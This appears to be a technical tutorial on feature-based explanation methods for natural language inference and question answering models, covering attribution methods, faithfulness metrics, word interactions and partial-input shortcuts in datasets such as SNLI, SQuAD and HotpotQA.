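# Feature-based explanations of natural language inference and question answering models

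## What do these models do, and what is a feature-based explanation?

A feature-based explanation shows which pieces of an input a machine-learning model relied on to produce a particular output, usually as one number per piece. In natural language processing, the pieces are most often words, and the explanation is commonly displayed as a sentence with some words shaded darker than others. Researchers developed the standard methods largely on image recognition and text classification, where a model takes one input, such as a film review, and returns one label, such as positive or negative. In natural language inference and question answering, the model instead receives at least two texts and must determine how they relate.

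For some years, the usual model for both tasks was a fine-tuned encoder, a network such as BERT that processes all the text at once and that users train further on examples of a single task. Now people often use a large language model, which is trained to continue text. They put the question and some documents into its prompt and let it write the answer. The same basic explanation methods work for both kinds of model, with adjustments.

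### The tasks

In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave crowd workers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given this premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Their dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 premise-hypothesis pairs.

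These labels depend on whether the two sentences are taken to describe the same situation. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues therefore had workers write every hypothesis as another caption for the photo the premise describes, so the dogs in the field and the pets on the couch are the same animals.

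Fact checking is the same task as natural language inference, where the claim is the hypothesis, the evidence is the premise, and the labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. The standard dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), has 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. In practice, fact checking differs in that the system must first find the evidence in Wikipedia, and sometimes it needs several sentences. To verify that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous US county, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

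In extractive question answering, one of several forms of the task, the answer is a span, meaning a run of words in the supplied passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of 107,785 such question-answer pairs. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" the system must pick the word "gravity" out of a paragraph on meteorology. A typical neural model gives each token (a word or a fragment of a word) one score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end. It uses these scores to choose among all the spans in the passage, a much larger set than the three labels used in natural language inference.

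Answering yes/no questions is closer to inference, since the model assigns one of two labels to the question and passage together. BoolQ pairs such questions with Wikipedia passages, and is one of seven datasets in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations.

Multi-hop questions need facts from more than one place. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 examples by showing crowd workers paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles and asking them to write a question that needs both. One question is about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and only the paragraph on another album connects Wood with the answer, Malfunkshun. Yang and colleagues call Wood a bridge entity. Other questions compare two things, and some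 of these have yes-or-no answers, such as "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" The workers also marked the sentences they had used, which are called supporting facts.

The last form is free generation from supplied documents. A search component or a user puts documents into the prompt, and a language model writes an answer in its own words. Older datasets still serve here. The evaluation of *KGCaRe* (2026), a system in which language models answer from retrieved context, uses 500 HotpotQA questions. If $q$ is the question, $D$ the documents and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the answer, the model's log-probability for the whole answer is a sum over tokens:

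$$\log p(y \mid q, D) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid q, D, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

So there is no fixed list of labels at all, though there is still a number to explain.

### What an attribution is

An input feature is whatever unit of the input receives a score. For now, take it to be a word or token. Let $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be an input with $n$ features, and let $f(x)$ be the explained output, the one number whose value the explanation divides up, such as the probability of the label "positive". An attribution method is then a map

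$$x \;\mapsto\; (a_1,\dots,a_n) \in \mathbb{R}^n,$$

where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to $f(x)$. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, define it in this way for text, and add that people usually give the scores a causal reading: a change to a high-scoring token should alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one.

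The output being explained has to be a single number, so each explanation covers one class at one time step, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. An inference model with three labels therefore has a separate attribution for each label for the same pair of sentences, and a word that counts towards entailment may count against contradiction.

A feature's contribution must also be measured against something. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of the features, arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare with the case where it is missing. The baseline for an image might be all black, but text has no equally obvious choice, and the rule for taking a word away (the removal operator) affects every score. In *Local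 Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review the main families of methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this sort.

### Five ways to compute the scores

Occlusion is the simplest method: take a feature away and see how much the output falls.

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the technique for images, with a grey square that covers one region after another. For text, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

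Sentiment classification is a typical use of the method. One example sentence from Madsen and colleagues is "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which the model labels "positive" with a probability of 0.91. Suppose that deleting each word in turn gives the following invented values.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| year | 0.90 | 0.01 |
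| 's | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| best | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| and | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| most | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| unpredictable | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| comedy | 0.89 | 0.02 |

"Best" contributes the most to the model's confidence, and "unpredictable" contributes less. The score for "most" is negative because the model becomes more confident without it. Li and colleagues treat negative scores as clues to errors. For example, their model does better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" when "bonehead" is removed. For $n$ features, the method runs the model $n+1$ times, which is nine times in this case.

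However, occlusion removes only one word at a time, so it can understate the importance of words that provide similar evidence. Suppose that deleting "best" and "unpredictable" together lowers the probability by 0.39, to 0.52. Their separate scores add up to only 0.32, because the word that remains partly makes up for the one deleted. If two words were complete synonyms, both scores could be close to zero.

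LIME removes many words at a time and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a text by a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which words are present. They sample many such lists at random, run the model $f$ on each shortened text $z$, and look for a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that comes close to the model's outputs. The weights $w$ are the scores. In full, the explanation is

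$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to shortened texts that remain close to the original, where $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets. The term $\Omega$ limits the number of words with a non-zero score so that a person can understand the result. The method runs the model once per sample, whatever the length of the text, and Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 samples in one timing example. They also note that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear summary.

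The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Put the features in a random order, add them to an empty input one at a time, and note how much the output rises when feature $i$ arrives. The average over all possible orders is the score of $i$. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ features. Then

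$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the comedy example, suppose only "best" and "unpredictable" are players and the other six words are always present. Adding "best" first raises the probability from 0.52 to 0.84, and adding it second raises it from 0.66 to 0.91, so its score is the average of 0.32 and 0.25, which is 0.285. The same calculation gives "unpredictable" a score of 0.105, and the two scores now add up to the full increase of 0.39.

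Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all explanations that add one score for each present feature to a base value. They show that, among these, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions together. The scores and the base value must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features.

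The price is steep. An exact calculation needs every subset, which means $2^n$ runs. The average SNLI pair has about 22 tokens, so one pair would take some 4.2 million runs, and a paragraph is out of reach. In practice people sample. A single random order costs about $n$ runs, and the estimate improves with more orders. Lundberg and Lee also found a shortcut through LIME. Drop the limit on the number of words, and give each sampled subset of size $s$ the weight

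$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

and the regression returns Shapley values. They call this version Kernel SHAP. It puts the most weight on subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full.

Integrated gradients uses the inside of the model. The gradient of $f$ with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly, and a network's software can compute it for all features in one backward pass. A plain gradient can mislead, however. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit even though it produced the whole output. Their remedy is to move in a straight line from the baseline to the input and add up the gradients along the way:

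$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the score is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, the calculation uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its tokens, and the scores for the numbers that belong to one token are usually summed. The baseline may be a zero embedding or a row of padding tokens. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, each involving a forward and a backward pass. It also requires access to the model's weights.

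Attention weights are the cheapest option. Many networks contain a component that combines token representations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ into a weighted average. A small learned function gives each token a relevance value $e_i$, and the weights are

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}.$$

The model computes attention weights as part of each prediction, so one run is enough to obtain them. But the weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against a label, and in an ordinary classifier they are the same for every label. They also apply to representations that already contain information from neighbouring words. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing is probably why attention weights do not, in general, give faithful explanations. A transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's language models, has many sets of attention weights in each layer, so using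 them as an explanation requires choosing among them or averaging them.

These methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Another example from Sundararajan and colleagues is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the function rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right because the two methods divide the same total by different rules.

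### Faithfulness, plausibility and their measures

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which will produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions with no guarantee that the model used them. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, since people will act on it.

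Readers can misinterpret a faithful score. Schuff and colleagues point out that people tend to fill in an explanation with their own idea of sensible reasoning, so they may discount a punctuation mark even when its importance score is high.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure if people have marked the words that justify the right answer. Such a subset of the input, offered as the reason for a prediction, is a rationale. Let $r$ be the model's rationale and $h$ the human one, each a set of tokens. Precision is the share of $r$ that lies in $h$, recall is the share of $h$ that lies in $r$, and token F1 combines them:

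$$P = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|h|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

DeYoung and colleagues also compare whole phrases using intersection over union, $|r \cap h| / |r \cup h|$, and count a predicted phrase as a match if the value exceeds 0.5 for some human phrase. When the explanation gives each word a score instead of selecting a set of words, they gradually lower a threshold on the scores, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve (AUPRC). These measures don't test whether the model used the words.

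For faithfulness there is no answer key, because nobody can observe directly what a network relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such tests, still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem: all the available measures are proxies, and they rest on different assumptions. The two most common proxies come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let $f$ be the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input, $x \setminus r$ the input without the rationale, and $f(r)$ the same label's probability when the model receives the rationale alone. Then

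$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability of the model's prediction drops substantially when the highlighted words are removed. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because it measures how much the probability drops when only those words are kept. If the rationale for the comedy is "best" and "unpredictable", comprehensiveness is 0.91 − 0.52 = 0.39. If those two words alone gave 0.88, sufficiency would be 0.91 − 0.88 = 0.03.

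Both formulas need a definite set of words, and most attribution methods produce a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues cut the ranking at the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. They also offer a version that avoids a single cut-off, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Let $r_k$ be the highest-ranked words up to step $k$, with $r_0$ empty, and average over $K$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\bigr].$$

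Their steps are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. The sufficiency version replaces $f(x \setminus r_k)$ with $f(r_k)$. With steps of one and two words, the comedy's comprehensiveness AOPC is (0 + 0.25 + 0.39)/3, or about 0.21. In texts as short as an SNLI pair, 1 percent is less than one token, so the smallest steps depend on rounding.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is exactly that word's occlusion score, so the test probably favours methods that work by removing words. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection about images, which is that a score may drop after a perturbation because nothing like the damaged input appeared in the network's training data. The same objection applies to a sentence with half its words missing. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a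 badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

Simulatability takes another route and checks whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model. Let $s$ be a simulator, either a person or a second model, who guesses the output label $\hat{y}_i$ that the explained model gives to input $x_i$. Let $E_i$ be the explanation. A common form of the measure is the gain in correct guesses over $m$ inputs:

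$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x_i, E_i) = \hat{y}_i\bigr] \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x_i) = \hat{y}_i\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The target is the model's label and not the correct one, so a good explanation should help the simulator foresee mistakes too. In another design the simulator studies explanations for some inputs and then predicts the model's behaviour on new ones without help. Human simulators are slow and expensive, and researchers often replace them with a model. Madsen and colleagues think this makes the results too optimistic, since a program may profit from patterns in the scores that no person would notice.

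## Why is a list of important words not enough when a model compares two texts?

In a film review, the word "best" supports the label "positive" largely by itself, but when a model compares two texts, a word often matters only because of a word in the other text. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*, give the example of a premise about a man playing an electric guitar and a hypothesis about a man playing banjo. Their model correctly labels the pair a contradiction. The contradiction depends on "guitar" and "banjo" together, and a list that scores each word separately can't show that connection.

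### Three models with the same explanation

Suppose three models score the pair "a man playing an electric guitar" and "a man playing banjo" for contradiction, and only "guitar" and "banjo" affect the score. All three models output 0 when both words are hidden and 1 when both are visible. When only one is visible, the both-words model outputs 0 because it requires both, the additive model outputs 0.5 because each word adds 0.5, and the either-word model outputs 1 because either word is enough.

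The table gives each word's Shapley value, which averages over the two possible orders, and its occlusion score. By symmetry, "guitar" and "banjo" get the same scores.

| Model | Output with one word visible | Shapley value of each word | Occlusion score of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-words | 0 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Either-word | 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

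The Shapley explanation is 0.5 and 0.5 every time. But if someone deletes "guitar", the score for contradiction collapses in the both-words model, halves in the additive model and stays put in the either-word model. More generally, let $p$ be the output with only "guitar" visible and $q$ the output with only "banjo" visible. Then

$$a_{\text{guitar}} = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}, \qquad a_{\text{banjo}} = \frac{1 + q - p}{2}.$$

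Only the difference between $p$ and $q$ affects the scores, so any model with $p = q$ gets the same explanation. If the three models move smoothly between their values as $x_1x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, integrated gradients also gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0.5 each in all three.

Occlusion distinguishes the three models here, but for the either-word model it gives "guitar" and "banjo" a score of 0, the same as "a". A pair of synonyms causes the same problem. If the explanation highlights both words, comprehensiveness is 1 and sufficiency is 0 for all three models, so these metrics can't tell them apart. An interaction score, which measures what two words do together beyond their separate effects, would.

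Occlusion also fails when there is more than one comparison. If the hypothesis becomes "a woman playing banjo", a model that compares the right words might add 0.5 when "man" appears with "woman" and 0.5 when "guitar" appears with "banjo". A model that compares the wrong words might add 0.5 for "man" with "banjo" and 0.5 for "guitar" with "woman". In both models, all four words have an occlusion score of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 0.25, so neither list shows which model compares the wrong words.

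Real explanations have the same problem. For the guitar pair, the top four words in Chen and colleagues' single-word explanation are "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a", and nothing shows which belong together. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, describe a worse case from HotpotQA. A model correctly answered "yes" to a question that depended on two films both being documentaries. Integrated gradients and a learned mask (a trained choice of which words to keep) both gave high scores to "documentary" in each film's description, so a reader would probably think the model had compared the two. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed either word or both to "romance".

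### Models that can do without one of the texts

The either-word model would label the guitar pair a contradiction from the word "banjo" alone, without using the premise. In 2018, several groups found that real models could do something similar.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It used only single words and two-word sequences, yet it predicted 67.0% of the test labels correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from several genres, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the most-common-label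 baseline on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for a model given both texts (80.6%).

The clues come from the way crowd workers write. Workers can quickly contradict a caption by negating it or by saying that everyone is asleep, so "nobody" and "sleeping" point to contradiction. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause and tend to be longer. "Outdoors" and "animal" point to entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the instructions showed every SNLI worker the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors."

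Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

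Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started instead from models trained on both texts. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word from the hypothesis or question, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. It leaves the premise or passage intact. They estimated importance from gradients, which gave the same deletions as occlusion, and tried several deletions at each step to find the shortest result.

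Reduction left an average of 1.50 words in the SNLI hypothesis and 2.27 in the SQuAD question. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers' F1 score on SQuAD, however, fell from 80.6 with the original questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones, and their accuracy on SNLI entailments fell from 76.4% to 27.7%.

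One SQuAD passage gives the practice grounds of both Super Bowl teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. The importance scores also changed as words were removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. A list of scores for the full question does not show these changes.

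Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about meaningless fragments. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average length of reduced SQuAD questions rose to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Input reduction is therefore better evidence of how models treat unnatural fragments than of which words they use in a complete question.

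Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used attributions to find neglected words and then tested the finding with complete questions. They applied integrated gradients to three question-answering models for images, tables and passages. The baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage left in place, so the scores covered only the question words.

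The image model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" But "symmetrical" had a low importance score, and the model also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were. It kept more than half of its original accuracy when every word except "color" was deleted from all the questions, and 44.3% when the questions were deleted entirely.

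Mudrakarta and colleagues used these scores to attack the models by putting empty phrases made of generic, high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words", in front of the questions. Three such phrases together cut the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, while three empty phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", cut it only to 46.9%. The table model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with four high-scoring phrases, and to 27.1% with the control phrases. Because the control phrases did much less damage, the results are good evidence that the high-scoring words drive the models' answers.

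Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 cases of an earlier attack by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which adds an answer-like sentence to a SQuAD passage. The attack failed in 63% of cases where the added sentence contained none of the question's nouns or adjectives with high importance scores, and in 40% of the other cases. So the model seems to match certain question words against the passage. The researchers had to work out this link between the two texts themselves, because the scores covered only the question.

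### Do large language models still do this?

Language models often answer without any training on the dataset in question, so they have less opportunity to learn its quirks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them, along with fine-tuned encoders, by removing whole classes of words from both the premise and the hypothesis. Taking out the nouns removes "guitar" and "banjo" alike. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survives,

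$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on normal inputs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the accuracy on damaged ones and $c$ the accuracy of guessing. For the encoder RoBERTa on MultiNLI, $R$ was 72, which means that accuracy fell from 87.8% to only about 73% without nouns.

When inputs were damaged, the systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), but was tested on only 400 items per task. Damaged inputs also make language models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI items without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this tendency where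 they had the models' answer scores.

Memorisation could explain the difference, since MultiNLI is old and widely copied. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written to avoid its clues. When they instead removed the function words that carry those clues, the models kept less of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. This suggests that the clues explain the difference better than memorisation does.

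New data may not be cleaner either, now that language models write some of it. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on similar data written by GPT-4.

In question answering, models' reliance on partial inputs varies greatly with the dataset. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four small OLMo models on questions without their passages. They answered 2% to 6% of the SQuAD questions correctly and 3% to 9% of the HotpotQA ones. On BoolQ they scored 36% to 61%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing yes or no. The tasks in *CL-bench* (2026) depend on new or obscure information in the prompt, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 when that information was removed.

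Models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. All did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on superficial clues, such as a number looking "messy", but more often they recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options or tried to guess the missing question. When they guessed the question and then answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning only as weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can succeed without the question by using the knowledge the question was meant to test.

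### What a partial-input result proves

A classifier trained only on hypotheses must rely on the clues they contain, but a model trained on both texts can also use the premise. To test whether models do this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked examples that a model without the premise, or a simple word-counting model, had labeled correctly. They rewrote the premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl from a green field to the Sahara and sat her on the ox, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

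A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI predicted the new label after most of these edits. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for neutral to entailment, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, in which a further sentence strengthens or weakens the hypothesis, and accuracy there was about 75%.

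*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reported a less reassuring result on a larger scale. The researchers took examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset, and counted how often the label changed. It should nearly always change to neutral, because the new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis. This test would expose the either-word model, which would still predict contradiction because "banjo" would remain in the input. SNLI was unsuitable because its captions are so alike that only 70% of random pairs were neutral.

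Fine-tuned models changed their label in 47% to 82% of cases on MultiNLI, but in 97% or more on RTE, a smaller inference dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, a random passage changed the answer about 98% of the time, even though models trained on the question alone also did well there. The presence of clues in a dataset therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model depends on them. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on MultiNLI, but its rate of label changes fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. A high rate doesn't rule out every shortcut, since Elazar and colleagues note that a model could achieve it just by checking whether the two texts share words.

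A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input model, which sees only one of the two texts, fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber added a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. When the premise contained code word A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral, and the other code words worked the same way. One code word alone gives no information about the label, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can get every label right from the code words alone. As with the both-words model in the guitar example, Shapley values would split the credit equally between the two code words without indicating that they work only as a pair.

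SNLI itself contains a natural version of this. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, cutting the classifier's errors by 15%. One such noun was "camera", for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". "Camera" doesn't contradict crying, but in the training data children near cameras are usually smiling.

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, found another such clue in the hard part of SNLI. They ranked each premise's hypotheses by how many words and phrases they shared with the premise, then labelled the closest match as entailment and the most distant as contradiction. This crude rule was more accurate on the hard examples than on the easy ones.

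## What should count as a feature, and which output should it explain?

To explain a film-review classifier, researchers usually score every word, treat any word as removable, and explain the probability of the predicted label. Madsen and colleagues take most of their survey's examples from this kind of task because most interpretability methods apply to it. When the input is a question and a passage, researchers have to decide which units to score, which of the two texts may change, how to remove parts of it, and which output value to explain. Each decision can change the explanation even when the model and attribution method stay the same.

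### The unit that gets a score

Ye and colleagues use the HotpotQA question "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The answer is no. The shortened context has two sentences. One gives Eyharts's date of birth and describes him as a French Air Force general, engineer and astronaut. The other gives Walter's date of birth and describes him as a German physicist, engineer and former astronaut.

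Ignoring punctuation, the question has 9 words, the Eyharts sentence 20 and the Walter sentence 18. A tokeniser would split some of the names, so there are more tokens than words. The number of subsets in an exact Shapley calculation depends heavily on the unit used as a feature.

| Input features | Number of features | Subsets to test |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 47 | about 141 trillion |
| Context words, question fixed | 38 | about 275 billion |
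| Context sentences, question fixed | 2 | 4 |
| Pairs of one question word and one context word | 342 | about 10¹⁰³ |

Word scores can show that the model depends on "French", or on something irrelevant such as a birth date. But as with "guitar" and "banjo", they can't show what the model compared the word with. One model might check each man's nationality against "Germany" in the question. Another might only check whether the two nationalities match, and would wrongly answer yes for two French astronauts. "French" would score high for both models. A low score for "Germany" might identify the second model, but a high score wouldn't prove that the model had compared "Germany" with "French".

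Sentence scores take so little computation that they can be calculated exactly. Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.50 with the question alone, 0.90 with only the Eyharts sentence added, 0.40 with only the Walter sentence, and 0.95 with both. The Shapley value of the Eyharts sentence is then (0.40 + 0.55)/2 = 0.475, and that of the Walter sentence is (−0.10 + 0.05)/2 = −0.025. These invented scores would show that the model relies on the Eyharts sentence, which is reasonable because one French astronaut settles the question. But a model that reacted to the name "Léopold" and ignored "French" could produce the same scores.

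Pair scores would distinguish the model that links "French" with "Germany" from the one that links "French" with "German". However, "French" and "German" are both in the context, so their pair is not among the 342 question-context pairs but among another 360 that join the two biographies. Even a full list of pairs can miss a relation among three words, such as "both", "Germany" and "French". Changing "both" to "either" in the question would make the answer yes. There are 3,240 such triples, each with one word from the question and one from each biography.

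There are 10¹⁰³ subsets only if each pair is a link that can be switched off separately. Deleting words can't switch off a single link, because deleting "French" breaks all nine of its links to the question at once. Testing a pair by deletion means running the model with both words, without each of them, and without both. Testing all 342 pairs this way, with the rest of the input left in place, takes 390 runs.

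Phrases fall between words and sentences. They keep names such as "French Air Force" together, and a parser can find them automatically. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes MExGen, a system for language models that can split its input into words, phrases or sentences. Whole documents are coarser still. HotpotQA's standard setting gives the model ten paragraphs, and treating each as one feature gives 1,024 possible subsets.

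The amount of computation required often determines the choice of features for language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to the sentences of a prompt and runs $2^N$ altered prompts for $N$ sentences or 1,000, whichever is smaller. For prompts of up to nine sentences, it therefore runs as many altered prompts as there are subsets of sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that fitting a linear model like LIME's takes a lot of computation when the features are tokens.

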